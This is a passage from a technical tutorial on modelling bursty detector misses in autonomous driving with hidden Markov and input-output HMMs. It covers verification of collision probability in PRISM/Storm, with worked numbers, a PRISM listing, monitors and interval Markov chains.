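For example, let x be 1 in rain and 0 otherwise. With a = −4.60 and b = 1.12, p is 0.01 on a dry road and 0.03 in rain.

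The forward algorithm works as before, except that it looks up p and r in each frame. Baum–Welch becomes harder, because dividing expected counts no longer gives the new weights and the software has to search for them in small steps. Local maxima can also be a serious problem. Bengio and Frasconi trained their model to recognise seven simple formal grammars from example strings, with 20 random starts for each setting. For three of the grammars, only two or three of the 20 starts produced a model that classified all the training strings correctly.

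The car's own speed can be an input. At 7 metres per second, the braking car's collision probability was about 2 in a million if outages last a fixed time and 11 in a million if they cover a fixed distance. To find out which is true, engineers can fit

ln[r/(1 − r)] = a + b ln(speed)

and the same form for p. A value of b near 0 indicates a fixed time, and a value near 1 a fixed distance. The log must cover several speeds.

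### Inputs can act on transitions or on error rates

Suppose that rain raises the braking car's overall miss rate from 9.8% to 21.5%. One way to model this increase is to triple the transition probability p to 0.03 and keep the other parameters fixed. Another is to keep p and r fixed and raise e_G, the miss rate in the clear condition, from 0.02 to 0.15.

| | Dry | Rain acts on p | Rain acts on e_G |
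|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.098 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Mean miss run (frames) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Runs of ten or more misses | 3.2% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Ten misses in a row (collision) | 0.0046 | 0.0116 | 0.0048 |

If rain raises p, degraded periods start more often and the average run of misses gets longer. If it raises e_G instead, it adds isolated misses in the clear frames, so the average run gets shorter and the collision probability barely changes, even though the miss rate has more than doubled. A confusion matrix for rainy frames would be the same in both cases, but the chance of a miss after a miss would differ.

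As a first guess, distance probably raises the error rates, because a distant pedestrian is small in every image, while a row of vans probably starts outages by blocking the view. An input can also affect both the error rates and the start of outages, as Bengio and Frasconi's model allows.

The name "input–output HMM" covers more than one kind of model. *Experiments on the Application of IOHMMs to Model Financial Returns Series* uses it for models in which inputs affect the outputs "and possibly" the transitions. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025) uses it for a model with a fixed transition matrix, in which each hidden state has its own logistic curve that turns the inputs into the probability of a yes-or-no output. If a detector is modeled this way, the inputs can change how often misses occur within a degraded period, but not how long the period lasts.

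There is some evidence that the surroundings affect transitions. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies software that forecasts the paths of other road users, and divides its errors into a low-error and a high-error mode. The switching pattern differed between a highway dataset and two urban ones. These are forecasting errors, so the result may not carry over to missed detections.

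### The hidden condition lags behind its inputs

When an input changes, p and r change immediately, but the share of degraded frames takes time to follow. Suppose the braking car turns into a street lined with vans, where p is 0.03 instead of 0.01. If it stays there, the degraded share will rise from 10% to 25%. Each frame closes 12% of the remaining gap, so after five frames the share has reached only 17%.

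Ecologists who use HMMs to study animal behaviour often ignore this lag. They compute the long-run share of time the model would spend in each state if an input stayed at one value, then report that as the state's share whenever the input takes that value. Vienken, Koslik and Langrock (2025), in *Inference on state occupancy in covariate-driven hidden Markov models*, show that this shortcut can be badly wrong when inputs change quickly. In their example, the bias was largest for extreme input values, which rarely lasted long. One of their remedies is to simulate long, realistic input sequences, run the fitted model on them, and average the state probabilities at each input value.

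The same shortcut can distort the estimated collision probability. If the pedestrian comes into view just as the car enters the street, the probability is 0.0046, the same as on the open road. Starting the calculation from the street's long-run share of 25% gives 0.0116, which is 2.5 times the correct value. If the car has just left the street, starting from the open road's long-run share underestimates the probability. Starting the verification model well before the pedestrian appears, and letting the inputs change as they would on the road, avoids both errors.

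### Autoregressive models and the Volvo data

In an autoregressive HMM, each output depends on the previous output as well as on the hidden condition. For a detector, this can represent the similarity between neighbouring images. Suppose that in the degraded condition the braking car's detector misses 90% of frames after a miss and 40% after a detection. The average miss rate over a long degraded period is still 80%, but the probability of ten misses in a row within a degraded period is 0.8 × 0.9⁹ = 0.31, compared with 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 when misses in that period are independent. The collision probability rises from 0.0046 to about 0.013.

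*Car that Knows Before You Do* (2015) combined autoregression with input-driven transitions to predict a driver's next manoeuvre. *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs* (Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, 2018) adapted this design to model sensor errors. The data, recorded on European country roads and highways, came from a Volvo production system that combines radar and camera. A Velodyne lidar on the same vehicle supplied the ground truth.

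The error to be modelled is the difference between the two systems' readings of an object's distance along the road. Training used about 12,000 tracks, each following one object, and validation used about 2,000.

Listo Zec and colleagues compared three models with four hidden states each. The first is a plain HMM. In the second, the expected error in state i is

μ_i(1 + a_i · x + b_i × previous error)

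where x holds five inputs from the lidar data, including the object's length, its angle and the car's speed. The third model uses the same formula and also lets the inputs set the transition probabilities through a softmax. Comparing the second and third therefore isolates the effect of input-driven transitions.

| | Plain HMM | Autoregressive, fixed transitions | Autoregressive, input-driven transitions |
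|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, in units of 10⁴ (higher is better) | 5.8 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Mismatch in the distribution of errors | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Mismatch in the distribution of step-to-step changes | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Average trajectory error | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Trajectory error, first example track | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Trajectory error, second example track | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

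The table only partly supports Listo Zec and colleagues' conclusion that the third model was the best. Autoregression brought the largest gain in likelihood. Input-driven transitions lowered the average trajectory error slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67, and reproduced the overall distribution of errors much better. But they lowered the log-likelihood by 10,000, or about five per validation track, so a typical track had about 150 times the probability density under the fixed-transition model. If the inputs include a constant, the second model is a special case of the third, so the third model's lower likelihood suggests overfitting or a poor local maximum.

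Trajectory error is also a doubtful measure for a model of random errors. It compares randomly generated tracks with the recorded one, so it favours models whose tracks vary too little. None of the measures assesses missed detections or closed-loop safety, because the study covered only position errors and left system-level tests to later work.

### A transition matrix for every zone

The perception error model that Piazzoni and colleagues published in 2023 covers misses. It divides the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres deep, and sorts objects into four levels of visibility, from less than 40% visible to more than 80%. Each combination of zone and visibility has its own two-state transition matrix, which gives the probability of a detection after a detection and after a miss. When the model detects an object, it also adds normally distributed errors to the object's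 distance and angle.

The paper calls this model an HMM, but its two states are visible in the log, so it is an observed Markov error model whose transition probabilities depend on inputs. Within one zone and visibility level, it has the same limitation that made the braking car's collision probability 4.6 times too low. Zones and visibility levels account for some persistent causes of misses, but not for fog or low sun. Piazzoni and colleagues left weather to future work. *EMPERROR* (2024) adds that per-object models like this one can't reproduce errors that depend on the rest of the scene, such as duplicate detections.

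Each combination needs seven numbers, two for the transitions and five for the position errors. There are 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 combinations out to 50 metres, which makes 1,680 numbers. The nuScenes data contain 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or 40,000 annotated frames. Smoothing compensates for sparse data, but it links only zones that share an edge and have the same visibility level. The annotations are half a second apart, so the braking car's whole window for detecting the pedestrian spans only two or three steps of the model.

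Piazzoni and colleagues fitted the model separately to a camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar. Besides the jaywalking pedestrian, they simulated a slow vehicle ahead and both hazards together, with 500 runs per setup in each scenario. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 61.6% of runs behind the slow vehicle and in 59.0% of runs with both hazards. With the other two setups, it never came that close. The camera car did worse with the pedestrian alone, coming within a metre in 99.2% of runs, because there was no slow vehicle ahead to reduce its speed.

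These experiments show that a fitted error model can distinguish sensor setups by their effect on safety. Because they include no comparison with independent errors, they do not show that the memory in the transition matrices matters. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that a full validation would require physical tests.

### Cutting continuous inputs into bins

Distance and speed vary continuously, but a DTMC has a finite number of states, so engineers divide each input into bins. The verification model uses the values of p, r and the error rates for the current bin. Engineers can estimate these values separately for each bin, which is the simplest case in Bengio and Frasconi's paper. The Baum–Welch updates then only require dividing expected counts. Alternatively, engineers can fit one logistic curve to all the data and use its value in each bin.

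Estimating p and r separately for each combination of conditions takes a lot of data. Three bins for distance, four for visibility and three for rain make 36 combinations, and so 72 values to estimate. If the 900 degraded periods in the three-hour log were spread evenly, each combination would have 25, and the relative standard error of r would rise from 3% to 19%. Logistic curves for p and r need only eight weights if each input is a single number.

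Real data are spread unevenly, and the bins that matter most for safety may be among those with the least data. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) used 85 nuScenes scenes and distance bins 10 metres wide. The nearest bin contained 152 pedestrian annotations, of which the detector missed 121. Many of these annotations presumably show the same person in successive frames, so there were fewer than 152 independent observations.

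Wide bins have the opposite problem, because they hide differences between the cases they combine. Suppose one visibility bin contains two equally common kinds of pedestrian, and the detector misses one kind in 70% of degraded frames and the other in 90%. The average miss rate is 80%, as in the running example. But the probability of missing all ten degraded frames is the average of 0.7¹⁰ and 0.9¹⁰, which is 0.19, while 0.8¹⁰ is 0.11. The true collision probability is therefore 0.0081, not 0.0046.

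Cleaveland and colleagues tested the effect of bin width in a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 detector outputs from 500 slow approaches to a parked car, built error models with different bin widths, and compared the predictions with 500 braking runs, 330 of which ended in a crash. Models with one estimated detection rate per bin never gave a range that contained the observed safety probability. After allowing for sampling error, the range contained it only when the bins were narrow. Adding a margin for variation within each bin made the range contain it at every bin width, but also made the range wider. A logistic curve with its own confidence interval failed for narrow bins because the detector's true curve had a different shape. Their detector model has no memory, so a hidden-state version would need similar margins for p and r.

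### When an input is itself unobserved

An input is useful for verification only if the verification model can generate it. The plant model supplies distance and speed, but weather and parked vans need models of their own. Weather is easier to model because it persists for minutes (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026), so for a property that covers ten seconds, the model can choose the weather once at the start. If it rains half the time and rain acts on p, the braking car's collision probability is the average of 0.0046 and 0.0116, or 0.0081. If nobody knows how often it rains, the model checker can report the worst case, 0.0116.

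Sometimes the log doesn't record the weather either. The resulting error depends on which parameter the weather affects. If rain changes only p, a model fitted to the pooled log has p = 0.019 and r = 0.09, and its collision probability is again 0.0081. This average is correct, but it hides the higher risk in rain. If the weather changes r, the pooled log mixes short and long degraded periods, and a geometric distribution can give badly wrong probabilities for the long ones. If the weather changes e_B, pooling understates the risk in the same way as a wide visibility bin.

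One solution is to treat the missing input as a second hidden chain that changes more slowly than the first. *Nested hidden Markov chains for modeling dynamic unobserved heterogeneity* (2012) develops models of this kind for grouped data. Another solution is to give each drive its own random shift in the transition probabilities that stays fixed throughout. *A two-state mixed hidden Markov model for risky teenage driving behavior* (2015) compared such shifts with adding a hidden state. Random shifts between drivers improved the AIC of a plain two-state model from 3,549 to 3,493, while a third state worsened it to 3,563. A finite verification model can approximate the shifts by using a few types of drive and choosing one at the start.

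Recording the input is better where possible. *Hidden Markov models for alcoholism treatment trial data* (2010) found that random differences between patients explained more of the variation in transition probabilities than any measured input did, and recommended that future studies record as many additional inputs as possible.

The car may not know the weather while driving, even if the log records it. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for each condition solved this but require the car to recognise the condition, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog. A verification model can therefore make p and r depend on fog, but its controller should slow down for fog only if the car has a sensor that detects it.

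## Putting the error model into PRISM or Storm with the plant and controller

A collision depends on the detector, the controller and the car together, so a single Markov chain, called the product model, has to combine the fitted error model with the controller and the car. Each state of this chain consists of the plant state s (such as distance and speed), the controller's memory c (such as whether it has already braked) and the hidden condition h.

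In each frame, the detector produces an output z, the controller reads z and updates its memory, the plant moves, and the hidden condition may change. The probability of going from one product state to another is

P((s, c, h) → (s′, c′, h′)) = T_s(h, h′) × sum of α(s, h, z) over all outputs z that lead from (s, c) to (s′, c′)

Here T_s(h, h′) is the probability that condition h′ follows h when the plant is in state s, and α(s, h, z) is the probability of output z. With only one hidden condition, T_s is 1 and the formula reduces to the confusion-matrix construction.

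### The braking car as a PRISM program

Engineers describe each component as a module in PRISM's language, which Storm also reads, and either tool builds this matrix by multiplying the probabilities. A module has variables and commands of the form `[action] guard -> probability : update + ...`, where a prime marks a variable's new value. According to the PRISM manual, a module can read any other module's variables but can change only its own, and commands with the same action label run at the same time.

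```
dtmc

const double p = 0.01;    const double r = 0.09;
const double eG = 0.02;   const double eB = 0.8;

module condition          // 0 clear, 1 degraded, 2 not yet drawn
  h : [0..2] init 2;
  [start]  h=2 -> 0.9:(h'=0) + 0.1:(h'=1);
  [move]   h=0 -> 1-p:(h'=0) + p:(h'=1);
  [move]   h=1 -> r:(h'=0) + 1-r:(h'=1);
endmodule

module detector           // 1 = pedestrian reported
  z : [0..1] init 0;
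  [look]   h=0 -> eG:(z'=0) + 1-eG:(z'=1);
  [look]   h=1 -> eB:(z'=0) + 1-eB:(z'=1);
endmodule

module controller         // once on, the brakes stay on
  brake : [0..1] init 0;
  [decide] true -> (brake'=max(brake,z));
endmodule

module car                // frames driven without braking
  k : [0..10] init 0;
  [move]   brake=0 & k<10 -> (k'=k+1);
  [move]   brake=1 | k=10 -> true;
endmodule

module turn
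  t : [0..3] init 0;
  [start]  t=0 -> (t'=1);
  [look]   t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [decide] t=2 -> (t'=3);
  [move]   t=3 -> (t'=1);
endmodule

label "collision" = (k=10);
```

The first step draws the initial condition from its long-run shares. After that, the `turn` module makes every frame run in the order look, decide, move. When k reaches 10, the car can no longer stop in time. The query is

`P=? [ F<=31 "collision" ]`

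and the answer is 0.0046, the same as the matrix calculation gave. The bound is 31 because, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains, a time bound on a DTMC counts transitions, and this model uses one transition to start and three for each frame. With `F<=10`, the query would cover only three frames and return zero.

The turn flag affects the result because PRISM computes every update from the values before the step. If all the modules moved at once, a report would take an extra frame to reach `brake` and another to reach the car. Eight misses would then be enough for a collision, and the computed probability would be 0.0087, nearly twice the correct value. Leaving out the action labels would be worse, because in a DTMC PRISM then picks one of the enabled commands at random, so the modules would run in no fixed order.

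Guards can also make the error rates depend on the plant. Suppose a degraded camera misses 90% of frames in the first half of the approach and 70% in the second half, when the pedestrian is closer. Two commands replace the detector's second one:

```
[look] h=1 & k<5  -> 0.9:(z'=0) + 0.1:(z'=1);
[look] h=1 & k>=5 -> 0.7:(z'=0) + 0.3:(z'=1);
```

The collision probability drops slightly, to 0.0043. Guards on k in the `condition` module would likewise let p and r vary with k, so that, for example, degraded periods start more often beside a parked van.

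Published models of this kind have a similar layout. Watson and colleagues also use three PRISM steps per frame. The model in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) uses a turn flag and stores both the true state of the environment and the network's estimate of it. The controller reads only the estimate, while the safety properties refer to the true state. Each estimate is drawn from a memoryless confusion matrix, so a burst model would need one more variable for the hidden condition.

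### One hundred frames

The braking car's encounter lasts ten frames, so a short matrix calculation is enough. A model checker is more useful when misses can become dangerous at any time during a longer drive. Suppose the car follows a cyclist for 100 frames, or ten seconds. Each report lets the car restore a safe gap, and ten misses in a row lead to a collision. In the listing, the controller's update becomes `(brake'=z)`, and a frame with braking resets k to 0 unless k has already reached 10.

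A bound on the risk is easy to find by hand. The probability that at least one miss run reaches ten frames cannot exceed the expected number of runs that do. Such a run either fills the first ten frames or begins just after a detection, for which there are 90 possible positions. The probability of a detection followed by ten misses is P(10) − P(11), where P(n) is the probability of n misses in a row. The expected number is therefore

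P(10) + 90 × [P(10) − P(11)]

For the hidden model, this is 0.00462 + 90 × 0.00126 = 0.118. For the observed Markov model, it is 0.00100 + 90 × 0.00040 = 0.037.

| | Expected runs reaching ten misses | Exact collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Observed Markov | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Hidden (Gilbert–Elliott) | 0.118 | 0.107 |

The right-hand column shows the probability a model checker returns for `P=? [ F<=301 "collision" ]`. This probability is lower than the bound, most clearly for the hidden model, because a degraded period that produces one long miss run may well produce a second, and the bound is an expected number of runs that includes both.

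The observed Markov model's estimate is now too low by a factor of three, compared with 4.6 for a single approach. Under the hidden model, a run that reaches ten misses tends to continue for longer, so the extra misses lengthen existing runs as well as create new ones. The independent model's estimate is still too low by a factor of about 16 million.

### Why a hidden condition does not make the analysis partially observable

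The hidden state h is an ordinary variable in the listing, and the model checker sums over its values as it does over distances, so the model doesn't require methods for partially observable systems. The car cannot observe h, and the controller is realistic because no command in its module reads it.

Partial observability is a problem only when the model contains choices. PRISM's *Partially Observable Models* describes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as an MDP whose policy has no access to the exact state. *Building POMDPs*, in the documentation for Stormvogel, a companion to Storm, says that the policy must decide from the history of its observations. If the controller is fixed and the environment is purely random, there are no choices for a policy to make, so the product model is a DTMC.

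Designing a controller is different because the policy for an ordinary MDP can depend on the hidden state h. Suppose the braking car is allowed to make one approach in ten at half speed, and we use the model checker to choose which ones. The resulting policy slows down in exactly the 10% of approaches that begin degraded, and the collision probability falls to about 1 in 70,000. No real car could follow this policy, because blank frames on an empty road do not reveal whether the approach began degraded. A real controller can only choose approaches at random, which lowers the probability from 0.0046 to 0.0042.

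Environment choices cause a milder version of the same problem. If the model lets the pedestrian choose when to step out, `Pmax=?` gives the probability for the worst timing, in which the pedestrian waits for a degraded frame. The result is 0.046, ten times the original figure. This is a valid upper bound, but it assumes the pedestrian can tell when the camera is failing. If pedestrians and glare are unrelated, a random arrival time is more accurate and keeps the model a DTMC.

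POMDPs are much harder to solve, because a good policy depends on the probability it assigns to each hidden state, and that probability can take any value between 0 and 1. PRISM therefore approximates the answer on a grid of these values. According to the PRISM manual, the property's target must also be observable. For the braking car, engineers can declare "k=10" as an observation without revealing the other values of k. This is realistic because a car would presumably notice a collision.

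Calinescu and colleagues synthesised controllers without POMDPs because the available POMDP tools could not handle their combinations of requirements. They wrote each decision as an unknown parameter that may depend on the estimate but not on the truth, then searched for good parameter values. Such a controller reacts only to the current estimate and whatever else its state stores. To respond to a burst, it would need a memory of recent outputs, such as a counter of misses on a tracked object.

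Calinescu and colleagues also give their controllers the results of run-time checks on the network, such as whether its confidence exceeds a threshold. Each combination of results has its own confusion matrix. They prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. In a burst model, a check that fails more often in degraded frames would give the controller some evidence about the hidden condition.

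### Properties of the outputs: POCTL* and Marimba

Some questions concern the detector's outputs rather than collisions, such as how likely three misses in a row are from each hidden condition. The logic POCTL*, introduced in 2005, was designed for such questions about HMMs. It extends a standard logic for Markov chains by attaching an observation to the "next" operator, so that X_miss φ means "the current frame is a miss, and φ holds from the next frame on". The formula

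P<0.01 (X_miss (X_miss ( ... true)))

with ten nested operators holds in every condition from which ten misses have a probability below 1%. For the braking car, it holds in the clear condition and fails in the degraded one.

Hernández, Eder and colleagues (2015) built *Marimba*, which they believed was the first tool to implement the logic. Marimba combines each hidden state with each possible observation to turn the HMM into a DTMC. It then replaces the observations in the formula with labels on the DTMC's states and computes the probability of the resulting formula.

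The team tested Marimba on a robot that hands objects to people and uses a four-state HMM to decide when to let go. Each observation was a pair of electric currents in two finger joints. The 56,404 possible pairs were far too many for the tool, so the team grouped them into 13 regions and trained the model on 50 handovers. They used one property to find the states from which the model would produce a given pattern of four observations with probability above 0.88. Only "user grabs" qualified, with 0.89, and the check took 28.55 seconds on a laptop. Checking two properties about the hidden states took around 0.06 seconds each.

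POCTL* adds little to the listing for closed-loop safety, because the output z is already a variable that can be used in any PRISM property. Hernández and colleagues note that PRISM could check the formula that Marimba derives, although PRISM's method scales worse with the length of the formula. POCTL* is more convenient for examining a fitted error model before a plant and controller exist.

### Monitors that infer the condition

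A monitor reads the outputs while the car drives and raises an alarm when the system is probably in a dangerous state. For a detector, that state could be the degraded condition. The monitor could compute that state's probability in every frame with Bayes' rule, but a small finite automaton is easier to inspect and run. The difficulty is showing that the automaton raises the alarm after the right output sequences.

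In this example, the car is already tracking a pedestrian, so it can recognise a miss, and an alarm is due whenever the current frame is more likely degraded than clear. After a long series of detections, one miss raises the probability of a degraded frame to 0.33, and a second consecutive miss raises it to 0.95. A rule that triggers the alarm after two consecutive misses handles both cases correctly, but it fails to trigger the alarm after the sequence miss, detection, miss, when the probability is 0.79.

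van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, search for such errors automatically. Their method combines the HMM with the monitor and looks for a sequence of observations, up to a chosen length, for which the monitor gives the wrong verdict. If it finds one, a learning algorithm uses it to correct the automaton, and the search starts again. Engineers can set a lower threshold for "safe" and a higher one for "unsafe", and either verdict is acceptable in between, which may allow a smaller automaton.

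Checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even so, the prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² sequences, for HMMs with thousands of states. The guarantee applies to the HMM rather than to real driving, so a verified monitor can still raise its alarm too late if the fitted r is wrong.

In a closed-loop model, the monitor is another module. Its automaton reads z, the controller reads the monitor's alarm, and the product is again a DTMC.

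### How the number of states grows

The braking-car listing has only 221 reachable states, but the count multiplies with every object and every sensor with its own condition. A somewhat more realistic model has 20 speeds and one shared weather condition, either clear or degraded. Each object has 100 possible distances, a "two of three" tracking rule with three memory states, and a local obstruction that is present or absent. With n objects, the model has up to 20 × 2 × (100 × 3 × 2)ⁿ states. Adding a second camera whose view of each object can be obstructed separately doubles the factor in brackets, if both cameras feed the same tracker.

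| Objects | One camera | Two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 14 million | 58 million |
| 3 | 8.6 billion | 69 billion |

The PRISM website gives 10 to 100 million states as the normal range for the default engine on a typical PC. A model with two objects fits within that range, but adding a third makes it too large. Distances and tracker memory also multiply the number of states, so three objects would produce 540 million states even without the hidden conditions, which are therefore not the main cause.

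The number of parameters can grow faster than the number of states if engineers estimate every transition separately. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) describe driving by three yes-or-no attributes: whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is fast and whether it is braking for a hazard. That makes eight states and 56 possible transitions, one of which occurred only twice in their dataset. A fourth attribute would raise the number of transitions to 240. Modelling each cause as a separate two-state chain adds only two transition probabilities per cause, but assumes the causes are independent.

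Lumping reduces the number of states without changing the answer. It merges states that have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each merged group. For example, the car cannot collide once it begins to brake, so all braking states can merge into one safe state, whatever the condition or distance. If the model also takes one step per frame and draws the initial condition outside the chain, 22 states remain: ten approach frames in each of two conditions, one safe state and one collision state.

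Symmetry allows more states to be lumped together. If ten sensors are interchangeable and each has its own independent condition, the model can track only the number of degraded sensors, which has 11 possible values instead of 1,024 combinations. For three interchangeable objects, the reduction is at most about sixfold, which still leaves 1.4 billion states in the one-camera model.

Symbolic storage keeps all the states but stores the matrix compactly. PRISM can encode the matrix as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), a graph in which each path gives the bits of two states and ends at the transition probability between them. The graph stores repeated blocks of the matrix only once. The PRISM team has analysed some models with 10 to 100 billion states this way.

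According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, MTBDDs often perform poorly when a model contains many different probabilities. A Gilbert–Elliott model adds only a few, while an input-driven HMM with a separate p and r for each distance bin adds many. Grouping bins with similar values would help but make the model somewhat less accurate. Variable order also affects performance, and the PRISM website recommends placing closely related variables next to each other, which here would include h and z.

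### Separate models for separate conditions

Slow conditions such as daylight offer another way to keep the model small. Watson and colleagues turn each of their confusion matrices, one per environment condition, into a DTMC. They call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario, and they reduce each scenario to a summary with two parts. The vector b gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and the matrix A gives the probability of finishing in each non-error state. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

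(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

because the system can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second.

The case study applies the method to the TaxiNet taxiing system, with 20 steps per scenario. An error occurs when the aircraft strays more than eight metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The table gives the worst case over all starting distributions with at least a 0.9 probability that the aircraft is near the centre line and pointing roughly straight ahead.

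| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled, as if lighting were drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and a little over half the figure for a dark one. It may be reasonable as an average, since the mean of the two figures would be 0.29 if half of all runs were entirely bright and half entirely dark. Persistence affects this average much less than it affects the braking car's collision probability, probably because errors are so common in the dark that the aircraft can leave the taxiway without a rare, long sequence of them.

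A second case study used a simulated model race car that senses the track with lidar, with track segments as the "conditions". When the car had a probability of at least 0.9 of starting well centred, its probability of failure was up to 0.338 over four left turns and up to 0.069 over four right turns, and it never failed on four straights.

Computing all the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the race car, and combining them then took almost no time. Without summaries, PRISM took 7 seconds for two bright scenarios in a row and 482 seconds for 64.

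If the order of conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a proof rule that requires a set of starting distributions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε and otherwise ends in the same set. The probability of a failure in any k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For mixtures of bright and dark scenarios, they found such a set with ε = 0.306. This bound is safe, but it reaches 0.84 after five scenarios, so it has little practical use. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01.

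A model can use both scenarios and hidden conditions. For example, a known scenario can represent day or night, while a hidden condition inside it represents glare that comes and goes. The summary must then include the hidden condition in its states, so that a degraded period can continue from one scenario into the next. For the braking car's ten-frame approach, b is about 1 in 77,000 if the approach begins in the clear condition and 0.046 if it begins in the degraded one. To keep the collision probability below 1 in 1,000, no more than 2.1% of approaches may therefore begin degraded.

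## Guarantees when the error rates are only estimates

A model checker can compute the braking car's collision probability of 0.0046 to any precision, but the result holds only for the fitted model. Because the log contains only 20 degraded periods, varying e_B alone over its 95% range moves the result between 0.0024 and 0.0085. A car that has to stay below 0.005 could therefore pass verification even though its true collision probability is above the limit.

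A conservative model never gives a safety probability higher than that of the real system. The usual way to build one is to replace each uncertain probability with a range and report the worst result.

### Interval models and their worst case

An interval Markov chain has the same states as a DTMC, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. It represents the set of all DTMCs whose transition probabilities lie within these bounds. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) similarly bounds the transition probabilities for each action of an MDP. The standard algorithms require a lower bound above zero for every possible transition, so that all the DTMCs or MDPs in the set have the same transitions.

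Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to find the worst case. Take a degraded frame of the braking car's approach, with r between 0.05 and 0.13 and e_B between 0.75 and 0.85:

| Next state | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more miss, still degraded | 0.6525 | 0.8075 | 0.8075 |
| One more miss, now clear | 0.0375 | 0.1105 | 0.0425 |
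| Braking | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.84, which leaves 0.16 of probability to distribute. The algorithm gives as much as possible to the most dangerous successor, which reaches its upper bound after receiving 0.155. The remaining 0.005 goes to the next most dangerous one. The model checker repeats this in every state, working backwards from the collision. PRISM and Storm can both do this.

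### New values at every step, or one unknown value

This calculation amounts to letting an adversary choose the probabilities separately in each state. Each frame of the approach has its own states, so the adversary may use one value of r in frame 3 and another in frame 4. In the Gilbert–Elliott model, however, r has a single unknown value.

A parametric Markov chain can express this because its transition probabilities are formulas in named parameters, and each parameter has the same value wherever it appears.

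For ten misses in a row, the difference doesn't matter if each parameter has a separate range. A higher p, a lower r and higher error rates all raise the collision probability, so both methods end up with the same values.

The difference does matter if the parameters are tied. Suppose engineers know that 10% of frames are degraded, so p must equal r/9, but have only 20 degraded periods to estimate r from. Then r lies between 0.052 and 0.128, and the highest collision probability is 0.0066. An interval chain does not enforce p = r/9, so the adversary can combine the highest p (0.0142) with the lowest r. If the model starts well before the pedestrian appears, 21% of encounters then begin degraded, and the collision probability is 0.014. With two cameras whose conditions are independent, the overestimate grows from a factor of 2.1 to 4.5.

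The worst case can also require the same parameter to be low at one time and high at another. Suppose the lane-following car hands control to the driver after 20 degraded frames, and the danger is that vision returns within the next five frames, while both are steering. This is most likely when r is low for the first 20 frames and high afterwards. With any fixed r in the range, at most 8% of degraded periods end in those five frames. The adversary raises this to 17% by switching r from 0.052 to 0.128 at frame 20.

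Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* that an adversary who can choose new transition probabilities on every visit to a state can't make the probability of eventually reaching a target any higher or lower than one who chooses once per state. The extra pessimism therefore comes from treating one parameter as several unrelated ones in different states.

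Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Parameter Lifting* that checking an interval chain takes polynomial time, while solving a parametric chain exactly is about as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. As a compromise, parameter lifting checks the interval chain first and, if the result is too pessimistic, splits the parameter range and checks each piece. In their small example, the true maximum probability is 17.5%, but the interval chain gives 29.4%. Proving that the probability stays below 20% takes at least six interval chains, or one after a transformation that merges steps depending on the same parameter.

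For the braking car with p = r/9, splitting the range of r into four equal parts lowers the bound from 0.014 to 0.0087. With a model this small, a quicker option is to evaluate π M¹⁰ 1, a formula in four parameters, at thousands of points.

The adversary's freedom to vary r is useful if r drifts, for instance as fog thickens, because a parametric model with a constant r would then be too optimistic.

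### Intervals from counted detections

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts in TaxiNet's confusion matrix into a confidence interval for the safety of the taxiing aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues use a three-step method that also accounts for variation inside each cell of the model.

The method first divides the plant's states into bins, such as distance bands. For each bin, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that contains the true value with at least the stated probability. If the detector misses none of 100 frames in a bin, the estimated miss rate is zero, but the 95% interval reaches 3.6%. All the intervals must contain their true values simultaneously, so the method divides the permitted probability of error among the bins. With 20 bins and a total error probability of 5%, each bin gets 0.25%, and the upper end of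 the interval in this example rises to 6.5%.

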